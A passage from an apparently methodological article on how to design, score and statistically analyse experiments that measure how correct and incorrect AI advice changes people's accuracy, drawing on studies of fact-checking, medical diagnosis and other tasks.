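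The formulas give a useful first estimate, but they ignore complications such as unequal numbers of items or people who guess. Researchers can check a plan by simulation. They specify the unaided accuracy, the harm they want to detect and how much people and items vary, then have a computer generate at least 1,000 sets of answers with the planned numbers of people and items. They analyse each set exactly as they intend to analyse the real one, including any fitted model. The power is the share of sets with a significant result. If they repeat the simulation with H set to zero, about 5% of the sets should give a significant result, and a higher rate means the analysis produces too many false alarms. For simpler designs, Judd and colleagues provide an online calculator that allows for both people and items.

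Bogani and colleagues used simulation to choose a sample of 85 people in each of the four arms of their sparrow experiment. Each person saw only two misidentified birds, so by the formula, a comparison of two arms had 80% power only for a harm of about 15 points or more, assuming that ρ was 0.1 and variation between birds did not matter. The harm estimated earlier from their published averages was slightly smaller, at 14 points.

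A small pilot experiment can supply many of the values for a simulation. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a study of AI fact-checking, fitted a statistical model to pilot answers from 57 people and used it to simulate experiments with 100 to 500 participants. Power exceeded 80% with 300 participants, and the final sample was 304. The study used the pilot to estimate the effects as well as the variation between answers, which is risky because a small pilot seldom measures an effect well.

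*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with 100 patients in each arm. Survival is 94% with the treatment and 90% without it, so the estimated effect is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. If the true effect is 1 point, researchers who plan for 4 will recruit only a sixteenth of the people they need. A pilot on AI advice would also give an estimate too imprecise to plan a sample size from. With 20 people per arm, each answering five items on which the AI is wrong, the standard error of H would be about 8 points, as large as in the study by Si and colleagues. Such a pilot is more useful for checking whether items are too hard and how accurate people are without AI.

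Another common shortcut is to use a conventional effect size. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) entered the default value into a standard power calculator, which gave 230 people for four groups. With two groups, that default corresponds to a difference of half a standard deviation. If accuracy on AI-wrong items varied between people as it did in the GPT-3.5 study, this would be about 12 points. But the standard deviation shrinks when each person judges more items, so the same default then corresponds to fewer points, regardless of how many errors would matter.

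A better target is the smallest harm that would affect a decision. If a hospital would reject a system that lowered accuracy on AI-wrong items by 10 points, its experiment should be able to detect a drop of that size. With the other values from the GPT-3.5 study, this takes 117 people per arm instead of 59.

Gelman and colleagues suggest a way to check whether such a harm is realistic. They start with the effect when a treatment works as intended, halve it because the effect will be weaker for some people, and by default halve it again because half of the people may not respond at all. If wrong advice causes a 40-point drop among people who read and believe it, the average drop might be only 10 points. The default fractions are rough guesses, and the second is probably too pessimistic for an experiment that forces everyone to read the advice. But they help researchers avoid planning a study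 around the largest effect in the literature.

Researchers also need to recruit extra people to allow for those whose answers they will exclude. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* recruited 284 people and kept 233, or 82%. At that rate, a study needs to recruit 72 people per arm to end up with 59.

Exclusions were a bigger problem for Bogani and colleagues, who assigned 551 people to reach at least 85 eligible participants in each arm. They excluded an especially large number from the arm without AI. To avoid very unequal arms, they stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 and placed the other 151 in whichever arms needed more people. This weakens the comparison because people who arrive later may differ from those who arrive earlier. The researchers could have kept assigning people at random, but with a higher probability of placing them in the arm without AI, and compared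 the arms separately before and after the change. That would have made the arms more equal in size without letting the date of arrival bias the result, although it could not have removed any bias from the exclusions.

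## Scoring answers that are not simply right or wrong

The calculations so far count every answer as either right or wrong. But people can also decline to answer, swap one wrong answer for another, or give a number that is only somewhat off. Some errors also do far more damage than others.

### People who say "I don't know"

AI advice can make people much less willing to admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could answer or decline to answer each of six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time.

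In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model replied live in that study and failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. Study 1b used saved replies, so everyone who asked got an answer. There, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%.

Studies 2 to 4 also recorded how many answers were right. The table covers participants whose pay did not depend on accuracy, and each cell gives the share without AI and then with it. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

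| Study | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.6% → 10.0% | 17.3% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 88.6% |
| 3 | 27.8% → 10.5% | 31.7% → 1.7% | 40.5% → 87.8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 27.1% → 7.2% | 34.5% → 1.2% | 38.4% → 91.6% |

In Study 2, accuracy fell by 17.6 points, but wrong answers rose by 33.5 points. The difference, almost half of the increase in wrong answers, equals the fall in abstentions. These figures compare each group's overall shares, and nobody traced how individual answers changed. Still, people with AI declined so rarely that few of the lost right answers can have become abstentions. This supports Marcoccia and colleagues' conclusion that the advice turned some right answers into errors.

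The subtraction is valid only if the researchers divided right answers by all six questions, not just by the questions people answered. They seem to have done so, because Study 4's accuracy analysis includes all 853 participants. People without AI declined more than a third of the questions, so some almost certainly declined all six, and those people would have had no accuracy score if only answered questions counted.

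Accuracy fell by a similar amount in all three studies, 17 to 20 points, but the increase in wrong answers ranged from 34 to 53 points. Unaided people in Study 2 declined to answer less often than those in the other studies. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that having to rate their confidence after each question encouraged them to guess. Both arms therefore need the same option to decline and the same encouragement to use it.

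Two of the 18 saved AI replies, a green turtle and a white uniform, match accepted answers in the researchers' key. Someone who copied every reply could have scored about 11%. People with AI scored roughly the same in Studies 2 and 3, so many of their few right answers may have come from the AI.

Calculating accuracy only for answered questions can make good advice look harmful. Suppose unaided people answer only the 50 of 100 questions they feel sure about, and get 40 right. People given correct advice answer all 100 and get 75 right. Accuracy on answered questions falls from 80% to 75%, although the number of right answers almost doubles. Because the two arms have answered different questions, random assignment no longer makes them comparable.

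It is better to report right, wrong and declined answers as shares of all items, and then decide how to score each. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants in Study 2 ten cents for a right answer, deducted ten cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining. Under this rule, people without AI lost $1.21 per hundred questions and people with it lost $6.36, a difference of $5.15. If declining had cost as much as a wrong answer, the difference would have been $3.22.

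A doctor who is unsure can order another test. *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making* describes an experiment with wrist injuries and an AI tool from before 2025. Physicians asked for an additional CT scan in 28% of cases without the tool and 14% with it. When the researchers counted "I don't know" as a false answer, average correctness rose from 89% without the tool to 95% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. This scoring counts admitted doubt the same as a wrong diagnosis, although doubt may lead only to an extra scan and some delay for the patient.

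### Swapping one wrong answer for another

On a multiple-choice item, advice can move people from one wrong option to another without changing accuracy. Researchers can detect this by comparing how often each arm chooses the wrong option that the AI recommends. For example, if the right answer is A and the AI recommends C, they can compare the share of people in each arm who choose C.

| Answer | Without AI | With AI |
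|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 40 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 15 |
| C (the AI's answer) | 15 | 45 |
| D | 20 | 10 |

Net harm is 10 points, but the share choosing C rises by 30. The other 20 points come from people who would have been wrong anyway. In general, the rise in the share choosing the AI's wrong option equals net harm plus the fall in the share giving other wrong answers or abstaining. If there are only two options and nobody can abstain, as in *AI Knows Best?*, the rise equals net harm. With four options, counting every wrong answer as over-reliance would include people who rejected the advice and chose a different wrong option.

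In the trial by Teng and colleagues, misleading explanations raised the wrong option they promoted by 44 points. Roughly 32 of those points came from other wrong options and 12 from right answers.

Swapped errors matter if the AI's wrong answer is more dangerous than the one it replaces. They also make a second opinion less useful when both people have seen the same advice, because it is harder for them to catch each other's mistakes. In the invented example, two people working independently without AI would give the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. With AI, they would do so 23.5% of the time, although the share of wrong answers rises only from 60% to 70%.

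*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured physicians' agreement with an AI's wrong suggestions, both when they saw the suggestions and when they didn't. Thirteen physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant, made by a company listed among the authors' affiliations, followed every conversation, but physicians saw its suggestions in only about half. It generated its suggestions live, and the researchers recorded the hidden ones too, so they could sort the unaided consultations by whether the AI was wrong.

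When the assistant was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, so this is only weak evidence that the suggestions misled physicians.

The published totals also allow a rough check for swapping. The check assumes that whenever the assistant was right, every physician who made the right first diagnosis counted as agreeing with it. Subtracting those diagnoses from all right diagnoses leaves the ones made when the assistant was wrong, which are 14 of 47 (30%) without visible suggestions and 6 of 51 (12%) with them. Wrong diagnoses other than the assistant's made up 30% and 31%. The additional agreement with the assistant therefore seems to have replaced right diagnoses rather than other wrong ones,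 but the numbers are small. The visible suggestions may also have changed what physicians asked, and so what the assistant then suggested.

### How far advice moves a number

When people answer with a number, such as a price or a probability, researchers can measure how far advice moves the group's average:

influence = (aided average − unaided average) / (advice − unaided average).

If people without advice estimate a risk at 40% on average, the advice is 60%, and people with the advice estimate 52%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the average did not move, and 1 means it moved all the way to the advice. Berger and colleagues calculated the same ratio for categorical choices, using the share of people who agree with the AI instead of the average.

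Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, used an unaided group to calculate this ratio separately for each case. They asked 554 people recruited online to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to be arrested or miss a court date if released before trial. The advice was a risk score from a statistical model with five inputs, far simpler than current AI. Participants in both arms judged defendants from the same set of 500, which gave about 14 estimates per defendant in each arm. The average influence was 0.61.

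The ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the unaided average, because the denominator is close to zero. Suppose the true unaided average is 42%, the advice is 44% and the aided average is 43%, so the influence is 0.5. The calculated influence would be −1 if the unaided people in the experiment happened to average 43.5%, and 3 if they averaged 44.5%. Green and Chen therefore excluded 112 defendants for whom the score and the unaided average differed by less than five percentage points. This removes the most extreme ratios, but an average of 14 estimates can easily be several points off, so some of the remaining ratios are unreliable.

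As with the proportions of errors removed, averaging first and dividing afterwards is safer. Doing so narrows the gap in Green and Chen's main finding about race. Where the score was higher than the unaided average, they calculated an average influence of 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, a gap of 26%. In these cases the score raised estimates by an average of 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, and on average it was about 11 points above the unaided average for both groups. Dividing these averages gives 0.68 and 0.57, a gap of about 19%. The difference between 7.5 and 6.3 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). It became significant when they analysed each aided estimate separately, but estimates for the same defendant share an unaided average and so are not independent. The evidence that the score affected estimates unequally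 by race is therefore suggestive at best.

How much advice influences people also does not show whether it helped them. Suppose the true value is 50, the unaided average is 40 and the advice is 65. If the advice moves the average to 52, it brings people closer to the truth, even though the advice itself was further off than they were. Researchers should also measure how far each person's answer is from the truth in both arms. Green and Chen used the squared difference between each prediction and what the defendant did, which fell from 0.244 without the score to 0.214 with it. The score alone was more accurate than either, at 0.193.

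### Missed cases and false alarms

In many yes-or-no decisions, such as cancer screening, one kind of error is much worse than the other, so researchers should calculate net benefit and net harm separately for items where the right answer is yes and items where it is no. The AI's two kinds of error can also affect people differently. In the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, missing marks seemed to mislead some readers, but false marks did not lead to more recalls of healthy women.

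Reporting only one kind of error can be misleading. With 50% as the dividing line, the false alarm rate in Green and Chen's experiment fell from 17.7% without the score to 14.8% with it. But where the score was below the unaided average, it lowered estimates by 14 points on average. Lower estimates reduce false alarms and increase missed violations even if people become no better at telling which defendants will commit violations.

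A single accuracy figure can also hide a trade-off. Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than AI advice and found more of the positive cases, but it was better at recognizing negative cases in only five. Someone who cared mainly about false alarms would have less reason to adopt it.

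Researchers can combine the two error rates for a particular setting. Suppose advice raises the share of diseased patients whom doctors miss from 30% to 36% and lowers the share of healthy patients whom they wrongly diagnose from 10% to 6%. The last column of the table shows how many times as harmful as a false alarm a missed case must be to cancel out the benefit of fewer false alarms.

| Patients with the disease | Missed cases added per 1,000 patients | False alarms removed per 1,000 patients | Break-even ratio |
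|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 39.6 | 66 |

Experiments often include a much larger share of diseased patients than a clinic would see. In an experiment where half of the patients are diseased, this advice would lower accuracy by one percentage point. In a clinic where 1% are diseased, it would raise accuracy by almost four points, and it would be worth using unless a missed case was more than 66 times as harmful as a false alarm. These estimates assume that doctors' error rates stay the same when the disease is rare, but doctors who expect almost every patient to be healthy may miss more cases both with and without advice. An experiment with a realistic share of diseased patients would therefore be more reliable, but it would need many more patients to measure the missed cases precisely.

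## Estimating the effects and comparing kinds of assistance

Once researchers have scored every answer, they can tabulate the four accuracies and subtract to get B and H. An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how the rest of the analysis works for comparing several kinds of assistance. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to check whether sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave its judgment. The researchers divided participants into ten groups of about 72. One group saw none of the fact-checker's output but could search the web, and the other nine saw different parts or versions of the output.

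The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. It was right on 60.5% of them, and people without it were right on 67.3%.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | | |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 8.0 | −2.5 |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 14.7 | about 16.5 |

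(The 45% comes from combining the 86% with the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

Showing reasoning together with judgments helped most where the AI was right and did the most harm where it was wrong. Overall, it raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, compared with 6 points for evidence alone, but that ranking depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with evidence alone, showing reasoning and judgments raised accuracy by about 7 points on sentences the AI judged correctly and lowered it by about 19 points on sentences it judged incorrectly. If those figures stayed the same, it would give higher overall accuracy than evidence alone when the AI was right more than 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident.

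### Intervals that allow for repeated people and items

The confidence intervals for B and H, like the sample-size calculations, need to allow for differences between people and between items. The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate them. A computer randomly draws a new set of people from each arm, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It draws a new set of items the same way, uses those items for both arms, and recalculates B and H. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each effect gives its interval. Redrawing both people and items tends to make the intervals slightly too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow.

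### A regression, term by term

Many researchers use a mixed-effects logistic regression instead. It predicts the log-odds of a right answer, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds are 0 when the chance is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. The model is

log-odds = β0 + β1 × aided + β2 × AI-correct + β3 × aided × AI-correct + person + item.

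"Aided" is 1 for answers in the aided arm, and "AI-correct" is 1 for items the AI gets right. Both are 0 otherwise. The table gives approximate values for the group that saw search results and evidence, calculated directly from the four accuracies.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β0 | Unaided accuracy on AI-wrong items (61.5%) | 0.47 |
| β1 | Effect of the display on AI-wrong items; a negative value means net harm | 0.11 |
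| β2 | How much easier unaided people find AI-correct items | 0.44 |
| β3 | How much the display's effect differs on AI-correct items | 0.33 |

The display's effect on AI-correct items is β1 + β3, or about 0.43. Jain and colleagues estimated 0.446 with their fitted model.

The person term raises or lowers all of one person's answers together, because some people are better at the task, and the item term does the same for everyone's answers to one item. Bogani and colleagues included both terms in their study of sparrow identification. Jain and colleagues included only the person term in this analysis. Neither model allowed the effect of the AI to vary from item to item, although some errors are much more persuasive than others. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about new items should add a term for this variation, called a random slope. If the software then cannot find stable estimates,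 they can use the bootstrap instead.

### From log-odds to percentage points

Log-odds are convenient for fitting the model but hard to interpret. For people who saw evidence, reasoning and judgments, the reported β1 was −0.768. At a starting accuracy of 61.5%, this lowers the log-odds from 0.47 to −0.30, which reduces accuracy by about 19 points, to 43%. The same coefficient would lower accuracy by only 5 points if people started at 95%.

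The actual averages gave a loss of about 16.5 points, and differences between people could explain the gap. Suppose half of the people would get 20% of items right alone and the other half 80%, and advice multiplies everyone's odds of being right by four. The first half rises to 50% and the second to 94%, so average accuracy rises 22 points, from 50% to 72%. A typical person who starts at 50% would rise to 80%, so calculating the effect for that person gives a gain of 30 points, which overstates the group's gain. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models* (2018) analyses how it arises.

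Researchers use the fitted model to predict every answer twice, once as if the person had the AI and once as if they did not. They average each set of predictions over the differences between people, then subtract the average without AI from the average with it. Doing this separately for AI-correct and AI-wrong items gives B and −H in percentage points. Bootstrapping can provide the intervals.

Converting log-odds to percentage points also affects the test of whether the AI's effect depends on its correctness. In log-odds, the test is whether β3 is zero. In percentage points, the effect is B on AI-correct items and −H on AI-wrong ones, so the test is whether the difference, B + H, is zero. The two tests can disagree. If advice adds 0.7 to the log-odds everywhere, β3 is zero, but accuracy rises by 17 points from a start of 50% and by only 2.5 from a start of 95%. *Linear Model and Extensions*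 (2024), a statistics textbook, notes that an interaction can be zero on one scale and not on the other. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), on models of social networks, calls the resulting difference in probabilities mechanical because it comes only from the shape of the logistic curve. Since B and H are changes in the share of right answers, B + H in points should be the main result, with β3 as a check on whether different starting points explain it.

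### Why "no significant harm" does not mean "no harm"

Jain and colleagues conclude that search results and evidence helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. For sentences the AI got wrong, they estimated a gain of 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. But an experiment can fail to find significant harm either because there is none or because the experiment is too small to detect it.

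To rule out harm, researchers first decide how large a loss would matter, say 5 points. They then check whether the whole interval for H lies below 5. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, only the upper end of the interval matters, and it lies 1.645 standard errors above the estimate. For an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss when the true effect is zero, each arm needs

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.615 × 0.385 / 0.05²,

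or about 1,170 independent answers on AI-wrong items.

The fact-checking experiment had only about 470 answers per group on low-confidence sentences that the AI got wrong. About 72 people per group judged an average of 36 sentences each from a pool of 611, which included about 111 such sentences. Even if those answers had been independent, the experiment would have had only about an even chance of ruling out a 5-point loss. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, it would have needed about 280 people per group for an 80% chance.

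The result was a little better than expected because the estimate happened to be a gain. The standard errors reported for other displays suggest one of about 4 points here, which gives a 95% interval from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 11. The one-sided test would just exclude a 5-point loss, but not if the display's effect varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 20 points, the figure used earlier to calculate how many items an experiment needs. The two groups differed by about 19 points on the same sentences, which is strong evidence that showing evidence alone misled people much less than showing reasoning with judgments, but the evidence that it did no harm at all is weak.

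Defining over-reliance as a statistically significant loss is also a problem because whether a loss counts then depends on the size of the experiment. Jain and colleagues found over-reliance among people who saw the AI's judgment and confidence, with a coefficient of −0.356 (p = 0.042), but not for several other displays, with coefficients as large as −0.343. These two coefficients correspond to losses of 8.7 and 8.4 points, a difference too small to justify treating them differently.

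The same caution applies to the claim that evidence helped only when the AI was right. The gain was statistically significant on sentences the AI got right and not on those it got wrong, but the difference between the two gains was well under two standard errors. As the researchers suggest, people may have benefited from good quotations even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### Why an old control group cannot be reused

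Jain and colleagues ran further waves of the experiment with the same pool of people. Between the first wave and the last, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, it rose from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment to 74.1% in the last wave. By then, the participants had practised this task and similar ones.

In the last wave, people who saw the fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence, scored 70.0% on the low-confidence sentences. This was 4 points lower than the unaided group from the same wave, a significant difference. Reusing the old unaided group would have made the display look helpful, with an apparent gain of almost 3 points.

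The researchers' headline result has this weakness. They tested a procedure that accepts the AI's judgment when its confidence is above 62% and otherwise takes a majority vote of people. The procedure was 91.3% accurate when the people had evidence from the AI and 89.3% accurate when they did not. But the unaided votes came from the first wave, and the aided votes came from a later wave that was open to everyone who had taken part before. In the last wave, when both groups worked at the same time, accuracy was 90.5% with the evidence and 90.3% without it. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because each sentence got fewer votes in the last wave, but practice could account for much of the original 2-point gain.

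The estimated benefit of evidence shrank in the last wave and was not significant, but this does not show that the benefit disappeared. One comparison of majority votes, on a slightly larger set of sentences, gave a coefficient of 0.084 with a standard error of 0.183. Its 95% interval, from −0.27 to 0.44, includes the overall benefit of 0.308 from the ten-group experiment. People could also take part in more than one group in the last wave, so some of those working without the AI may have picked up search habits from it.

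### Two readings of the same result

Xu and colleagues followed up this work with GPT-5-mini and harder questions, and showed people the model's two most likely answers. The table gives the accuracies behind the gains reported earlier.

| Items | Without suggestions | With two suggestions | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 that the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
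| 76 that the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Xu and colleagues infer over-reliance because the suggestions helped significantly where the model was right but not where it was wrong, and because people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. The study aimed to find out whether people can catch an AI's mistakes, and they did not do so reliably, since they got only a quarter of those items right.

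But people who saw the suggestions showed no net loss of accuracy on the items the AI got wrong, compared with people who had no suggestions. Their accuracy was, if anything, higher, and the interval excludes a loss of more than 2.2 points. That interval is somewhat too narrow, because its width matches a calculation that treats all 228 answers in each group as independent. Allowing for a correlation of 0.1 within people, and for the same variation between items as before, would extend it to a loss of about 4 points.

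We can infer little about over-reliance from the asymmetry alone, because someone who used the AI ideally, accepting every right suggestion and ignoring every wrong one, would also gain a lot on AI-correct items and nothing on AI-wrong ones. The asymmetry is also uncertain. The two gains differ by 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 26. The evidence is weaker still in log-odds, where the difference is 1.2 standard errors from zero instead of 1.7, because people started from a much lower accuracy on the AI-wrong items.

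The 61% figure also needs adjusting. Of the people who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong, 22.0% gave the right answer, which is possible only if one of the suggestions they saw was right. About 13 of every 100 answers on these items therefore matched a right suggestion, and about 48 matched a wrong one. People would have given some of those 48 wrong answers without the AI. To estimate how many, one would need to know how often the unaided group chose the suggested answers, and the published results do not include this.

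There are still good reasons for the researchers' concern. People without suggestions got only 19.3% of these items right, so a loss of 4 percentage points would be about a fifth of the right answers. A net gain can also include a loss on items where both suggestions were wrong, if it is outweighed by a benefit on items where the second suggestion was right. Xu and colleagues found 15 items on which both suggestions were wrong, most people without suggestions were right, and most people with them were not. Only three to five people answered each item without suggestions, so a few such reversals would happen by chance, but persuasive wrong suggestions would probably cause some too. Comparing both groups on all the items where neither suggestion was right would best test whether wrong suggestions misled people.

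The comparison has two other weaknesses. The researchers recruited the unaided group (424 people) and the group with suggestions (46 people) separately, rather than assigning people to them at random. They also let people in the unaided group use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. If many people used these tools, the unaided group had already received some of the benefit and harm of AI advice.

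Similar effects on AI-correct and AI-wrong items are an equally poor guide to over-reliance. Xu and colleagues also tested a method in which GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, passed the uncertain ones to people and combined the answers. They suggest that this method carries less risk of over-reliance because it had similar effects on both kinds of item. However, it raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on AI-wrong items and lowered it by 7.7 points on AI-correct ones, and neither change was significant. Because GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer, these changes also don't measure how well people resist the model's mistakes.

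### People who follow advice and people who reject it

Xu and colleagues also report that, when the model was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time and people who rejected both were right 28.9% of the time. People chose whether to adopt a suggestion, and those who knew the answer had more reason to reject a wrong one, so the 7-point difference can't simply be attributed to adopting suggestions.

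This gap can arise even if advice has no effect. Suppose 100 people answer a question without AI, and 25 give the right answer, 45 give a particular wrong answer and 30 give other wrong answers. Now suppose the AI recommends the common wrong answer and nobody changes their mind. The 45 people who already agreed with it count as adopters, and none of them is right. The other 55 count as rejecters, and 25 of them (45%) are right. Rejecting the advice therefore seems to raise accuracy by 45 percentage points.

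The same problem arises when researchers exclude people who did not use an option they were given. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, one group could correct the features that the AI had detected in each picture, such as a striped chest, and see whether its classification changed. Of the 86 people in this group, 30 never used this option. The whole group scored 83%, not significantly better than the 79% scored by people who saw only the AI's classification. Excluding those 30 people raised the group's score to 86% and made the difference significant (p = 0.049).

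People who try an optional feature may be more careful, and the researchers could not remove the less careful people from the other group in the same way. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it fully explains the result, because the same exclusion made no difference in their other experiment, on fraudulent emails. This is only modestly reassuring because carefulness may matter more for telling two sparrows apart than for recognizing a suspicious email. Researchers could test whether using the feature helps by randomly requiring some people to use it.

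### Comparing several displays

Comparing two aided groups shows which display is better but not whether either is better than no AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, the sepsis experiment described earlier, 228 physicians saw a recommended treatment, a list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid. They chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time with the recommendation, 47.9% with the options to consider, 42.9% with the options to avoid and 47.1% without AI. Physicians did 13 points better with the recommendation than with the options to avoid, but about 4 of those points came from their doing worse with the options to avoid than without AI. None of the three displays differed significantly from no AI.

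Direct comparisons between displays are misleading if the displays come with different advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave visual puzzles to five groups of 20 people. People without AI solved 24.6%, and the four aided groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its probabilities for each answer were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation. The difference among the aided groups was not quite significant. The probabilities and the explanations also came from different AI models, which may have failed on different puzzles, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles.

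Cohen and colleagues call accuracy on AI-wrong items the error recovery rate, but it includes people who would have been right without the AI as well as those who noticed and corrected its mistakes. They report only overall accuracy for people without AI, which isn't enough to calculate H. If unaided accuracy on the AI-wrong puzzles was also 24.6%, the explanations lowered accuracy on those puzzles by 8 points and the probabilities raised it by 13. If it was 40%, both displays lowered accuracy.

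A display that improves accuracy both when the AI is right and when it is wrong is better regardless of how often the AI is right. In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, on law-school admission questions, everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and some people also saw its written explanations. The explanations raised accuracy from 62.5% to 89.2% where the AI was right and from 27.5% to 47.5% where it was wrong. People seem to have used them to tell good answers from bad ones. (The paper gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for accuracy on AI-wrong questions, so at least one is probably a copying error.) The displays in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by contrast, mostly changed how often people agreed with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

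### Many comparisons and one plan

Testing many displays increases the chance of false positives. Comparing nine displays with an unaided group on both AI-correct and AI-wrong items takes 18 tests. If no display had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 60%. The tests are correlated because they share one unaided group, which changes this figure but does not remove the problem.

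The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method, which Cohen and colleagues used, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It gives the same protection against false positives and detects more real effects.

The p-values in the fact-checking experiment appear to be uncorrected for multiple comparisons. If we multiply them by nine to account for the nine displays, the harm from showing reasoning with judgments remains clearly significant. But the p-value for the overall benefit of the display with search results and evidence rises from 0.023 to 0.21, and the p-value for its benefit on AI-correct sentences rises from 0.009 to 0.08. The estimated benefit is also likely to be too high, because this display was singled out for scoring best. With groups of this size, the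 best of nine displays that had no effect would on average appear about 3 points better than no AI, which is half of the 6-point benefit found for search results and evidence.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also hide effects that matter. In the email experiment by Bogani and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's classification did roughly 12 points worse than unaided people on emails that the AI got wrong. The p-value rose from 0.018 to 0.218 after the researchers corrected for 12 comparisons between pairs of groups, only three of which measured net harm. If they had named this comparison in advance as a main question, they could have tested it with a much smaller correction.

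A paper may correct its p-values for multiple comparisons but not its confidence intervals, so readers should check whether the correction applies to both. For the recommended treatment in the sepsis experiment, the odds of a good decision were 1.69 times those without AI, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.58. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no effect, but the reported p-value is 0.077 because only the p-value is corrected for the number of comparisons.

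Researchers can avoid many of these problems by preregistering the analysis, which means publishing a dated plan before they see the results. The plan should name one or two displays and state that B and H, in percentage points, are the main results for them. Other comparisons can then be exploratory. The plan should also state the largest acceptable net harm, so that nobody can choose a convenient limit afterwards, and specify the regression, what to do if the software cannot fit it, and how to calculate the intervals. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people working with a language model, preregistered such a regression as a secondary analysis, with terms for each person and question and for participants' medical and legal experience. Its main test was a simpler comparison of two groups. But only ten people worked without any AI, too few to estimate B or H precisely with any model.

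The plan also has to specify which items and people to include. Jain and colleagues chose their 62% confidence limit because it gave some of the best results in the first wave, and they list as a limitation that they did not choose it on separate data. Bogani and colleagues recruited people in batches, and after each batch they checked only how many people had met the eligibility rules, not how accurate they were. If they had stopped as soon as a difference became significant, a false positive would have been much more likely.

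## What group averages cannot say about individuals

B and H are net figures, so more data cannot turn them into counts of the people whom the advice helped or misled. An experiment with a million people in each arm would measure both figures almost exactly, but it would still not show how many people gave a wrong answer instead of a right one because of wrong advice, since gains among other people could offset some of those losses.

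### Different changes behind the same averages

Each answer to an AI-wrong item belongs to one of four types, depending on whether the person would be right without the AI and whether they would be right with it. In the GPT-3.5 study by Si and colleagues, 49% of these answers were right without the explanation and 35% were right with it. Suppose first that wrong explanations destroyed 14 right answers in every hundred and never led anyone to the right answer:

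| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| Wrong without AI | 0 | 51 | 51 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Now suppose that they destroyed all 49 right answers and prompted 35 new ones:

| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Wrong without AI | 35 | 16 | 51 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

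An experiment measures only the totals, which are the same in both tables. The second table is far-fetched, because GPT-3.5 would have had to reverse every right answer, but a milder mixture, with 20 answers lost and 6 gained, would be unsurprising. The averages cannot rule out any of these possibilities.

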